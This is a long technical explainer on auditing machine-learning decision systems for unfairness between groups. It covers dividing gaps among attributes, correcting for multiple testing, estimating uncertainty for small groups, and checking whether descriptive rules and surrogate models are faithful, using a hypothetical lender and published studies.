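
An auditor who already knows which protected groups to compare can divide the gap between them among whole attributes, such as age, rather than among conditions, such as "under 25". *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) does this for a model that uses age, education, weekly hours and marital status to predict who earns more than $50,000. Among people who did earn that much, the share the model correctly identified was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women.

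The Shapley value is one of several rules for dividing such a gap among the attributes. *Equal surplus* gives each attribute the amount it contributes alone and splits the remainder equally. The *solidarity value* averages contributions within each combination of attributes, which brings the shares closer together. The table shows each attribute's contribution as a percentage of the total gap, calculated from the published figures.

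| Attribute | Equal surplus | Shapley value | Solidarity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 170% | 89% | 54% |
| Weekly hours | 45% | 58% | 36% |
| Years of education | −32% | 14% | 17% |
| Marital status | −83% | −61% | −8% |

Age ranks first and weekly hours second under all three rules, but age's contribution varies by a factor of three, and education's changes sign. An auditor can reasonably report that age matters most here, but "age explains 89% of the gap" would be too precise.

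An attribute with a negative figure narrows the gap. Marital status helped the model identify high earners of both sexes, but it helped more with women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that earlier researchers had named attributes such as marital status as the main source of unfairness between men and women. Positive and negative contributions can cancel out, so a model with no overall gap may still use some attributes in ways that favour men and others in ways that favour women.

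The separate figures for each group can help in choosing a remedy. If income raises approval rates for both sexes but does more for men, giving it less weight narrows the gap but lowers both rates. If an attribute raises the approval rate for men and lowers it for women, giving it less weight narrows the gap and raises the rate for women.

### Where an attribute has unusual influence

An attribute can matter much more for some people than for others. Among the lender's applicants under 25, the refusal rate is 26.7 percentage points higher for part-time workers than for the rest, but among older applicants it is 5.7 points lower for part-time workers.

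Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed a way to search for subgroups in which an attribute's importance differs from its importance in the whole dataset. They call the size of this difference the attribute's *feature importance disparity*. In most of their experiments, they averaged importance scores for individual predictions. Some of these scores came from SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among a person's attributes, and others came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of a record.

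An example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork shows why such differences matter. Suppose bright students in the majority study finance, while bright students in a small minority study mathematics. A program that looks for finance students will find most of the bright students overall but miss those in the minority, because studying finance is a poor signal of ability in that group.

The search looks for the subgroup with the largest disparity within a given size range, such as 1% to 5% of the data. It defines subgroups by weighted combinations of protected attributes rather than by if-then rules. The researchers describe each subgroup by the attributes with the largest weights, which gives only a rough idea of who belongs to it.

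They found large disparities in all four of their datasets:

- In the COMPAS data, the average SHAP importance of age was 0.012 for everyone and 0.41 in a subgroup defined mainly by being Asian-American.
- In US census data on income, the importance of education rose from 0.023 to 0.15, again in a mainly Asian-American subgroup.
- In data on school pupils, absences had almost no importance overall but strongly lowered predicted performance in a subgroup defined mainly by whether the parents lived together and where the family lived. This subgroup was 2% of an already small dataset.
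- In bank-marketing data, the largest SHAP disparity was only 0.016, for an interest rate in a subgroup defined mainly by marital status.

Using LIME on the census data, Chang and colleagues report that age was on average 225 times more important in one subgroup than overall. Their rounded averages, 0.11 for the subgroup and 0.0007 overall, give a ratio closer to 160. Both ratios are large mainly because the overall average is so close to zero. An average near zero does not mean that age has little influence, because age can raise some predictions and lower others.

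A large disparity also doesn't show whether a subgroup is treated badly. In the COMPAS data, the subgroup with the largest SHAP disparity had a false positive rate 40 points above the whole dataset's, while the subgroup with the largest LIME disparity had a rate 7 points below the whole dataset's. Both disparities were in the importance of age.

The search sometimes leads to a useful remedy. In a model predicting reoffending, the number of prior offences was much more important for a subgroup of mainly Native American and black men, who made up about 9% of the training data. The model's false positive rate for this subgroup was only about 1% higher than overall, and its accuracy about 1% lower. When Chang and colleagues trained a separate model for the subgroup, the false positive rate fell by 7.5% and accuracy rose by 7%. Removing prior offences from the original model reduced the disparity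 moderately but noticeably worsened performance. The researchers suggest that different policing of these men may have distorted the records, and neither remedy would correct that distortion.

They also warn that a disparity can arise simply because the attribute is correlated with those that define the subgroup. If a lender's model penalises youth, for example, age will have a larger average effect in a subgroup of mostly young people, even if the model applies the same penalty to every young applicant.

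### Bias probes

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposed a method for auditors who cannot see a model's individual decisions. The auditor submits one person from each protected group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between their outcomes. With two groups and yes/no decisions, this difference is −1, 0 or 1. The average over many random pairs is the gap between the groups.

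To see how this gap varies with an attribute, the auditor groups the pairs by their combination of values for that attribute and averages the answers in each group. Ajarra and Basu call the result a *feature-wise bias profile*. In the loan data, with age as the protected attribute, the profile for working hours would be as follows. Each figure is the younger applicant's refusal rate minus the older applicant's, in percentage points.

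| | Older applicant part-time | Older applicant not part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicant part-time | 37.5 | 31.8 |
| Younger applicant not part-time | 10.8 | 5.1 |

The figures 37.5 and 5.1 compare people with the same working hours, while the other two mix the effects of age and hours.

That mixing is a problem when the auditor ranks attributes. Ajarra and Basu rank attributes by the 90th percentile of the figures' absolute values, so the largest differences determine the ranking. Suppose a lender decides purely on income and treats men and women with equal incomes identically. A poor woman and a rich man will still get different decisions, and income will rank high. Comparing only pairs with similar values would avoid this. Ajarra and Basu warn that the profiles measure neither ordinary feature importance nor causal effects.

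The method was tested on COMPAS, German credit and student data. In the COMPAS data, the estimated disparities were larger for non-white people with several arrests and varied with the number of prior arrests. In the student data, past failures and time spent going out were associated with larger differences between girls and boys.

The method estimates the overall gap accurately. On COMPAS, its error was 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for an earlier auditing method. In a version designed for dishonest owners, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the owner could falsify answers with a probability of 40%. However, these figures measure error in the gap between whole groups, so they do not show how accurate the profiles are or whether the attributes are in the right order.

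### Correlated attributes and causes

When two attributes carry the same information, the Shapley value divides the credit between them. Suppose every applicant under 25, and nobody else, has a youth account. If the auditor adds "youth account" to the rule "under 25 and part-time", the rule covers the same 500 people and has the same 30-point gap, but the attributes' shares of that gap change.

| Condition | Share without "youth account" | Share with "youth account" |
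|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Youth account | – | 7.5 |
| Part-time | 12.5 | 15 |

Part-time work now ranks first, although the lender's decisions are unchanged. Pastor and colleagues state that two identical conditions each receive half the original share. Half would be 8.75 points here, but the actual figure is lower because "part-time" also gains from the change. The halving is exact if the rule contains only the identical conditions.

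DivExplorer's pruning would drop the longer rule but still return both "under 25 and part-time" and "youth account and part-time", so the auditor would have to notice that they describe the same people. An auditor should check which conditions nearly always occur together before ranking them, and consider treating those as one condition.

An attribute missing from the data cannot get credit, and its effect may appear under a related attribute instead. If the lender refused people for having short credit histories, which were not in the auditor's file, every refusal rate in the loan table could be the same. Age would then still get 17.5 points and part-time work 12.5, even if the lender had never looked at either. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also note that Shapley values can give too much importance to irrelevant attributes.

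The same caution applies to Pastor and colleagues' analysis of 21,791 American law students. Black men with low entrance-exam scores had the lowest first-year grades of any subgroup, at 1.03 below average on a standardised scale. Race contributed most to this gap, the exam score contributed a little, and sex almost nothing. Pastor and colleagues treat the result as a warning that needs further investigation. The data contained only entrance-exam scores, earlier grades, race and sex, so the share assigned to race could include the effects of money, schooling or treatment by teachers.

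## Checking that the difference is real

An auditor can divide a gap among attributes and rank them even if the gap arose by chance. This is a particular problem in rule searches, because a program that scores thousands of subgroups and lists the worst will almost always find some large gaps, even if they are all due to chance.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the lender refuses 20% of applicants at random and records ten attributes with four values each, which gives 8,440 possible rules of up to three conditions. The auditor tests every rule at the usual 5% level, flagging a subgroup if chance alone would produce a gap that large or larger at most 5% of the time. The auditor would flag about 420 rules, all false alarms.

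The top of the list would look convincing even though every applicant faced the same 20% risk of refusal. If all values are equally common, a rule with three conditions covers about 156 applicants, and the highest refusal rate among the 7,680 groups of this kind would be around 32%. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸).

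The rule in the German credit data about people over 52 was based on only two people and could easily be a coincidence. If two of 18 people have the bad label and two are over 52, the chance that the same two people are in both groups is 1 in 153 if age and label are unrelated. That would pass a significance test at the 5% level, but searches of these data returned more than a million rules, so many could pass by chance.

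The table compares the young part-time workers with an invented group of 30 applicants, 11 of whom the lender refused.

| | 500 people, 250 refused | 30 people, 11 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 50% | 36.7% |
| Refusals expected at a 20% rate | 100 | 6 |
| Chance of at least this many refusals at a 20% rate | less than 1 in 10⁴⁹ | 2.6% |

Both groups pass a 5% test. But if each of the 8,440 rules covered 30 people, about 216 rules would have 11 or more refusals by chance.

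### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 8,440 rules, the threshold becomes 0.05/8,440, or about 0.000006. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search at or below 5%. The difference for the young part-time workers is still easily significant, but the group of 30 would now need 18 refusals instead of 11 to reach significance.

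Correcting for the number of tests makes the auditor miss more real differences. Suppose the lender's true refusal rate for the group of 30 is 40%, twice the average. The uncorrected test would detect this 71% of the time, and the corrected test only 2%. Searching only rules with one or two conditions reduces the number of tests to 760 and raises the chance of detection to about 10%, provided two conditions are enough to describe the group.

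Slice Finder stops once it has found enough rules, so the number of tests isn't known in advance. Chung and colleagues therefore use a sequential method called *α-investing*. The program starts with a small allowance for false alarms, such as 0.05. A test at the 1% level that finds nothing reduces the allowance by about 0.01, while a discovery increases it so that more tests can be run.

This method limits the share of false alarms among the reported rules but does not prevent all of them. That is reasonable for a developer who will investigate each rule anyway, but less so for an auditor who is about to accuse a bank of discrimination. The order of the tests also matters, because Slice Finder starts with short rules about large groups. If many of these early tests find no significant difference, less of the budget is left for testing small groups that need longer rules.

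### Testing on records the search has not seen

With *sample splitting*, the auditor searches one part of the records for rules and tests a shortlist of them on the rest. A rule that reached the shortlist by luck is unlikely to do as well again. The auditor also needs to correct for multiple testing only across the shortlist. For 20 rules, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

Splitting the records leaves a smaller sample for each stage. If the auditor splits the lender's records in half, about 250 young part-time workers remain for the test, which is plenty. Only about 15 of the group of 30 remain, and the difference would pass the test only if the lender had refused at least nine of them. With a true refusal rate of 40%, the chance of that is about 10%. The group must also reach the shortlist first, and many larger gaps that arose by chance may rank above it.

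Holstege and colleagues warn that the auditor must not use the reserved records to choose settings either, such as the minimum cluster size. Splitting the file protects only against chance differences. If the same clerical error affects both halves, the resulting gap will appear in both.

In the Dutch student-grant audit, the reserved fifth of the 2014 records covered 42,920 students and gave these results.

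| Cluster | "High risk" in the cluster | "High risk" outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3.4% | 25.6% | −22.2 points |
| Higher professional | 18.9% | 20.8% | −1.95 points |
| Vocational | 49.5% | 14.0% | 35.5 points |

All three gaps are significant, including the one of less than 2 points, which would arise by chance about twice in a million samples. With so many students, even a gap too small to matter is statistically significant.

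DUO scored these students with a fixed formula, and the file covered all the grant recipients it scored in 2014. The gaps for that year were therefore facts, not estimates. Testing whether they could be due to chance is relevant only to whether similar gaps would appear among other students.

### How often clustering finds bias that isn't there

Clustering produces far fewer groups than a rule search, but Holstege and colleagues found that it can still raise false alarms. In 1,000 simulations, they generated data on 1,000 people in five equal groups with different average attributes. In one version, the average outcome was the same in every group, while in the other it rose steadily from −1 in the first group to 1 in the last, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

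When the researchers compared the clusters on the same records the program had used to form them, they found substantial differences even in the version that had no real ones. On reserved records, these false differences disappeared, while the real differences in the other version remained visible but were slightly harder to detect.

Holstege and colleagues attribute the false differences to how the program selects clusters. But the program doesn't use the outcome when it splits the data, so much of the effect probably comes from ranking the finished clusters by outcome. Even when five clusters differ only by chance, one of them will have the highest average.

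Sample splitting alone still allowed too many false alarms. When the researchers tested each cluster at the 5% level on reserved records, at least one cluster appeared biased in far more than 5% of the simulations without bias. With five independent tests, this would be expected 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which for five clusters means testing each at the 1% level, reduced the false alarm rate to 5% or less but made real differences harder to detect. Holstege and colleagues reported the same results in the first version of their paper and presented these warnings as one of their main contributions.

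In a further simulation, the researchers gave everyone the same 50% chance of having a certain characteristic, then trained a model to predict it from unrelated attributes. The model picked up chance patterns, so its predictions differed between clusters, and an ordinary test often found these differences significant. It is harder to say whether these results count as false alarms, because the predictions did differ even though everyone had the same chance of having the characteristic.

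The researchers then tried a *permutation test*, which shuffles the true characteristic among the records 1,000 times to measure how large a difference arises when the attributes carry no information about it. A difference counts as real only if it is larger than that. The test rarely flagged a difference.

The right test depends on what the auditor wants to know. The permutation test checks whether the differences exceed what a model would produce from noise. But if a lender used a model whose differences came only from noise, applicants in some clusters would still get worse scores than others, for no good reason. An auditor concerned with how the lender treats people should not dismiss that difference.

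### Estimating a rate with its uncertainty

Instead of only passing or failing a rule, an auditor can estimate how uncertain its rate is. Pastor and colleagues do this in DivExplorer. They begin by assuming that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then update this assumption with the group's results. After *r* refusals and *a* acceptances, the likely values of the refusal rate follow a Beta distribution, Beta(*r* + 1, *a* + 1), with

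mean = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *a* + 2)

variance = (*r* + 1)(*a* + 1) / [(*r* + *a* + 2)² (*r* + *a* + 3)]

The mean is 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the young part-time workers, and 37.5% with a standard deviation of 8.4 points for the group of 30.

DivExplorer then divides the difference between the subgroup's mean and the whole dataset's mean by the square root of the sum of their variances. The result, *t*, is 13.2 for the young part-time workers and 2.1 for the group of 30. The usual threshold for a single test is 1.96, but a Bonferroni correction for 8,440 rules raises it to about 4.5.

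DivExplorer reports *t* for each rule without correcting for the number of rules. Its search of the Adult data returned 4,534 rules. If there were no real differences, about 227 of them would have a *t* above 1.96 by chance. The three rules with the largest gaps in false positive rate have *t* values above 25, so they would remain significant after a correction.

Some of the subtler findings are less secure. In the COMPAS data, *t* is 7.1 for the rule about black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, but only 2.8 for the corrective effect of having no prior offences among black men. The latter would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than about a dozen comparisons. An auditor who wants to rely on a corrective condition should check it on new records.

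The starting assumption can also exaggerate the evidence from tiny groups. It implies an average refusal rate of 50% before any data are considered, far above the lender's 20%. A group of one refused applicant would get an estimated rate of 67% and a *t* of 1.98, just over the usual limit. DivExplorer relies on its minimum support to exclude such groups.

### Different tests for large and small groups

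Many audits use a fixed threshold, such as a gap of 10 points, whatever the size of the group. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real differences in large ones. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the test according to the amount of data.

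The method counts favourable and unfavourable outcomes inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a normal approximation, in which the 95% interval for the gap is

(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*)

Here *p* and *q* are the rates inside and outside the group, and *n* and *m* are the corresponding numbers of people. For the young part-time workers, the gap of 31.6 points has an interval from about 27 to 36 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the method reports a difference.

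If any count is below 30, the method uses a Bayesian estimate. It starts from an assumption similar to DivExplorer's, draws many possible values for the rates inside and outside the group, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. For the group of 30, the interval is about 2 to 35 points.

Ferrara and colleagues compared the two kinds of interval on a model trained on the Adult data. The table shows the percentage of each group predicted to earn over $50,000 minus the percentage of everyone else, in percentage points. A negative figure means the group does worse.

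| Group, by the dataset's labels | People | Normal approximation | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" race, female, under 18 | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, male, over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White, female, over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The normal approximation gives a far too precise estimate for the two girls. The model predicted a low income for both, so the formula puts their group's rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the records, gave the same interval because resampling two identical results always produces the same rate.

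The Bayesian interval represents the uncertainty better but still depends on its starting assumption. After two unfavourable predictions, the central estimate of the favourable rate is 25%, compared with roughly 20% for everyone else, so the group appears slightly advantaged even though nobody in it got the favourable prediction. For groups this small, only the width of the interval is informative.

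The researchers also repeated their audits on 20 random splits of the data. For one small COMPAS group, a threshold of 10 points signalled unfairness in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive method never did. For a large group in the Adult data, the size-adaptive method detected a difference below the 10-point threshold. Choosing 30 as the cut-off made little difference, since the Adult data showed 1,097 violations with a cut-off of 20, 30 or 40.

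Size-adaptive testing does not correct for the number of tests. It tests each group at the chosen level, so at 5% it would flag the group of 30 however many other rules the auditor had tried. Even testing the roughly 80 combinations of race, age and sex in the COMPAS data could produce about four false alarms. An auditor can add a Bonferroni correction by using wider intervals.

Trying several measures of unfairness also increases the number of tests. Applying four measures to 8,440 rules makes 33,760 tests, even if only one result appears in the final report. Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every measure they tried, partly because someone could otherwise pick one that hides a real bias.

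### Groups too small to test

Ferrara and colleagues calculate how much evidence a small group can provide. If 30% of the population gets the unfavourable outcome, a group of ten needs at least six such outcomes before their method detects a disadvantage. If the rate is 50%, the group needs nine. At 90%, even a group in which everyone has the unfavourable outcome must contain at least 35 people for the method to detect a disadvantage. They call the range below that size the "no-power" zone, where no result could count as evidence of a disadvantage.

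Failing to find a difference in a small group therefore does not show that the system treats that group the same as others. Suppose the lender's true refusal rate for a group of ten is 40%, twice the average of 20%. The method would need at least five refusals to detect the difference, so it would miss it 63% of the time. If the lender refused three of the ten, the 95% interval for the refusal rate would run from 11% to 61%, which includes both the average rate and a rate three times as high.

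To support a claim of equal treatment, an auditor should first decide how large a gap would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. If the margin is 5 points either side of the lender's 20% refusal rate, the auditor needs records for about 250 people from the group, even if the group's observed rate is exactly 20%. For a minority of 80 applicants, the auditor would have to add records from other years or report that the data are inconclusive.

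## Checking that the rule fits the group and the system

A significance test shows whether a gap is more than chance, but an auditor can still describe a real gap with the wrong rule. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what it claims to explain. A rule is faithful to the group if it picks out the same people, and faithful to the decision process if the system uses the named attributes in the way the rule suggests. An auditor has to check both. In the Dutch student-grant audit, the profile of the vocational cluster described its members accurately but was misleading about how DUO scored older students.

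### Precision, recall and length

Suppose a clustering program returns a cluster of 600 of the lender's applicants, and the auditor describes them with the rule "under 25 and part-time". The rule covers 500 applicants, of whom 420 are in the cluster. Its precision is 420/500 = 84%, and its recall is 420/600 = 70%. It wrongly includes 80 applicants from outside the cluster and misses 180 of the cluster's members.

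The auditor should then recalculate the refusal rate for everyone the rule covers. Suppose the lender refused 230 of the 420 cluster members the rule covers, 20 of the 80 people it covers outside the cluster, and 40 of the 180 cluster members it leaves out. The refusal rate is 45% in the cluster but 50% among the people the rule covers, so quoting the cluster's rate beside the rule would be wrong. The rate for the members the rule leaves out is 22%, close to the lender's average of 20%, so the rule misses few of the refusals that make this cluster unusual.

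Adding a condition to a rule can never raise its recall, but it often raises precision. The table continues the example with invented alternatives.

| Description | People covered | Cluster members covered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 83.3% |
| Under 25 and part-time | 500 | 420 | 84% | 70% |
| Under 25, part-time and renting | 300 | 285 | 95% | 47.5% |
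| Under 25 and part-time, *or* 25 or over, part-time and with large debts | 590 | 495 | 83.9% | 82.5% |

*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) introduced a program that searches for rules that describe a cluster. It discards rules that cover too many cases outside the cluster, then compares the rest on precision, recall and number of conditions. It keeps a rule unless another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, so the user sees several rules, some shorter and some covering more of the cluster. For one cluster in the Adult census data, it returned "aged 16 to 35, with between a middle-school education and a bachelor's degree". This rule covers 92% of the cluster, and 4% of the people it covers are outside the cluster.

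Some long rules contain conditions that barely affect which people the rule covers. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) removes conditions from a rule as long as its membership stays nearly the same. One pruned rule about gene measurements covered 12 patients, as the original had, but it still had seven conditions, which is a lot for 12 people.

Several rules are better than one when a group contains different kinds of people. In the last row of the table, the second rule covers 75 older members that the first misses, with almost no loss of precision. A single rule could cover them only by dropping the age condition, which would also bring in hundreds of people outside the group. But a list of rules can become too long to read. Akash and colleagues needed nearly a hundred rules to cover 98% of the unfair pairs in the hiring program.

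The recall of several rules can't be added up, because the rules may cover some of the same people. In Macha and Akoglu's portrait test, one rule covered six of the nine labelled pictures and another covered five. Three pictures satisfied both rules, so the two rules together covered eight.

### Rules that fit equally well

Two rules can describe nearly the same people but suggest different reasons for their treatment. Suppose "part-time and under 25" and "part-time and under two years in the job" each cover 500 of the lender's applicants, and 460 people satisfy both. The lender refused 250 people in the first group and 235 in the second. The first rule suggests that youth counts against applicants, which may be age discrimination. The second suggests a concern about job security, which a lender might be able to justify.

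Comparing people who satisfy only one of the rules may show whether age or length of service better predicts refusal, which the refusal rates of 50% and 47% can't. If the lender refused 20 of the 40 young part-time workers with longer service and 5 of the 40 older ones new to the job, age is the better predictor. If it refused 12 and 8 instead, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sometimes different rules pick out exactly the same people in the data. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes a program that merges populations that are defined differently but contain the same records. An auditor should likewise report such rules together, since no analysis of those records can show which one is right.

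Near-ties are common. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) counted the small decision trees that scored close to the best possible. The score combined a tree's error rate with a penalty for its size. Researchers call such a collection of almost equally good models a *Rashomon set*. Many of the trees were the same decision rule written in different ways.

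| Data | Near-optimal trees | Trees with different logic |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast tumours | 24,052 | 4,657 |
| Responses to coupons | 666 | 55 |

A tree that checks age and then working hours can make exactly the same decisions as one that checks them in the opposite order. Some measures of an attribute's importance change with this order, although it is arbitrary. A follow-up paper, *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), presented a much faster way to remove such duplicates. The method also recognises duplicates that arise when trees cut the same numerical attribute at several points.

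Even without duplicates, more than 2,000 trees remain for COMPAS. Many of them may agree on nearly all real defendants, because two trees count as different if they disagree on even one possible record. But the choice between good models can affect an audit. According to *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024), rule sets with nearly the same predictive performance may differ in measured fairness. An organisation could therefore pick the rule set that shows the smallest disparity.

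Nobody can list all the good versions of a neural network in this way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) instead trains the same kind of network many times with different random settings and keeps the versions that perform almost as well as the best. This finds only the versions those runs happen to reach.

### When attribute rankings disagree

Models that make the same predictions can also give different rankings of the attributes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used SHAP to rank the attributes and made 93,510 comparisons between such models across 24 datasets. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. In one example, two models rated the same defendant as high risk, but prior convictions ranked first for one model, with 38% of the total importance, and age ranked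 first for the other, with 42%.

Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model. A tree-based model can represent the extra disadvantage of being both young and part-time, while a linear model has to spread it over the separate attributes. SHAP depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that agreed on every possible input would get the same ranking. But the models in the comparison had to agree only on the records in the dataset, and SHAP typically also runs them on artificial combinations of values. An auditor should therefore rank attributes using the lender's own model where possible, since another model that makes the same decisions on the dataset may produce a different ranking.

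Repeating the same analysis can also change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) attributes this to random steps in training the model and in choosing the background records that SHAP uses for comparison. It proposes rerunning the whole procedure with different random seeds to see how much the explanation varies.

### Whether the rule survives new samples

An auditor can check whether a rule depends on a few particular records by repeating the search on many random samples of the data. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) compared three programs that each produced nine rules from five splits of one dataset.

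| Program | What it favours | Rules found in all five splits | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | Accuracy | 0 | 0.85 |
| SIRUS | Rules that recur in resampled data | 2 | 0.74 |
| MOSS | Both | 4 | 0.83 |

MOSS first counts how often each candidate rule appears in resampled data. It then searches for the most accurate set of rules whose combined frequency exceeds a chosen minimum. In tests on about 30 datasets, a version that emphasised stability was 190% more stable than FIRE, an accuracy-driven program, and its R² was only 2% lower.

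Liu measures stability with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared rules divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If two sets of nine rules have four in common, the coefficient is 8/18, or 44%. But only identical rules count as shared, so "under 25" and "under 26" are treated as different even if no applicant is aged 25.

Comparing the people the rules cover is often more useful. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, do this with an index based on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. For the two rules about part-time workers, the similarity is 460/540, or 85%. An auditor can calculate it for the groups found in each pair of samples.

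Huang and colleagues study which patients benefit from a treatment. Even a little noise in the data can change a decision tree a great deal, so they first train a more flexible model to predict each patient's benefit, then fit a tree to the predictions. An auditor could do the same with predicted refusal rates. Huang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the best division as the data grow, but the proof assumes that there is only one, so it would not cover two equally good rules.

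*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, warns that results for small, highly specific subgroups are less likely to recur in other splits of the data. It recommends excluding progressively larger groups, starting with the smallest, to see whether the overall pattern remains.

Some findings may be stable even when the top rule is not. In experiments for *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), more than 80% of the near-optimal models remained near-optimal after the researchers changed 6% of a dataset. When different samples produce different top rules, the auditor should check whether the same few rules keep ranking near the top.

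Averaging many models, a common remedy for instability, does not always help. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested it in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* on models that infer causes of death from interviews with relatives. Averaging over random subsets of the data made unstable models more stable but could make stable ones less so, because choosing the subsets at random adds noise.

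### Changing the attributes and running the system again

A rule found in every sample may still include attributes the system never uses. An auditor who can run the system can test this by changing those attributes in real records. For the lender, the auditor would change the age of each young part-time worker to 30, keep everything else the same and run the model again.

If the model uses age as the rule suggests, the refusal rate should fall from 50% towards 12.5%, the rate for older part-time workers. If it stays near 50%, the model is probably using something correlated with age. The auditor can then restore the ages and change time in the job instead. This test can distinguish between two rules even if they cover exactly the same people.

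The auditor should also change the attributes together. If the model refuses part-time workers who are either young or new to the job, changing only one attribute will not help someone who is both. The auditor can also test the reverse by changing full-time applicants under 25 to part-time, which should raise their refusal rate from 23.3% towards 50%. When Akash and colleagues tested HyFair's rules by breaking their conditions, the network became much less sensitive to protected attributes.

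Small changes, such as raising an applicant's age from 24 to 26, are less likely than large ones to produce an implausible applicant. An auditor who has only past decisions can't run these tests and should say so beside the rule.

### A surrogate can miss the affected group

A rule may instead come from a surrogate model, such as a decision tree trained to imitate the lender's decisions. The surrogate's *fidelity* is usually the share of cases in which its prediction matches the system's decision. The auditor should measure fidelity on records not used to train the surrogate, separately for the affected group and everyone else.

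Suppose a surrogate reproduces every decision about the 9,500 other applicants but wrongly predicts acceptance for 158 of the 250 refused young part-time workers. Its fidelity is 98.4% overall but 68.4% in the affected group. It refuses only 92 of the 500 young part-time workers, or 18.4%, which is the same rate as for everyone else, so an auditor who studied the surrogate instead of the lender would find no gap in refusal rates.

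In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. For any two groups, the surrogate's gap minus the system's gap equals the surrogate's average error in one group minus its average error in the other. A wrongly predicted refusal counts as +1 and a wrongly predicted acceptance as −1. The surrogate above has an average error of −31.6 percentage points among young part-time workers and zero among the others, so it shows no gap, although the lender's gap is 31.6 points.

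Equal fidelity in both groups does not guarantee an accurate gap in refusal rates, because the gap also depends on the direction of the surrogate's errors. A surrogate could match the system's decisions for 90% of each group yet make all its mistakes in favour of one group and against the other. The auditor should therefore check fidelity and also compare the surrogate's refusal rate with the system's in each group.

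A surrogate may also be misleading by design. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) cites research in which a specially constructed explanation had high fidelity but made an unfair system appear fair. An auditor who receives a surrogate from the system's owner should test it on records the auditor has chosen.

### How much explanation quality varies

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity on four datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the worst group's fidelity fell below the average when the system was a neural network. LIME's simple models each describe one case, while the other two surrogates describe the whole system. An additive model sums the separate effects of the attributes.

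| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the differences are small, but those for law students are large. Comparison with the average also understates some differences. For income, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, three times the figure in the table. This ratio implies that the group with lower fidelity makes up about two thirds of the data, so it must be men. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise note that the group with the poorest explanations is not always a minority.

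Using fewer attributes made the differences larger for LIME and sometimes for trees, so a more readable surrogate may be less accurate for one group in particular. Retraining LIME's simple models with more weight on the cases they had got wrong reduced the differences in three of the four datasets. Giving each group an equal number of training examples did not reliably reduce the differences for trees.

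Fidelity also varies between clear-cut and borderline cases. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examined surrogates built around 50 cases close to a neural network's dividing line between two decisions. The average squared error was 0.2025 nearest each case and 0.0589 further out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the same probability, the surrogates scored 0.26 nearby and 0.79 further out. Someone who saw only the overall score of 0.74 would have little reason to suspect the poor fit near the dividing line, where a small change could alter the decision a person receives.

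*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared methods that show which words influenced a language model's prediction. Every method tested had gender disparities in explanation quality, even for models trained from scratch on unbiased data. Faithfulness was among the measures with the largest disparities.

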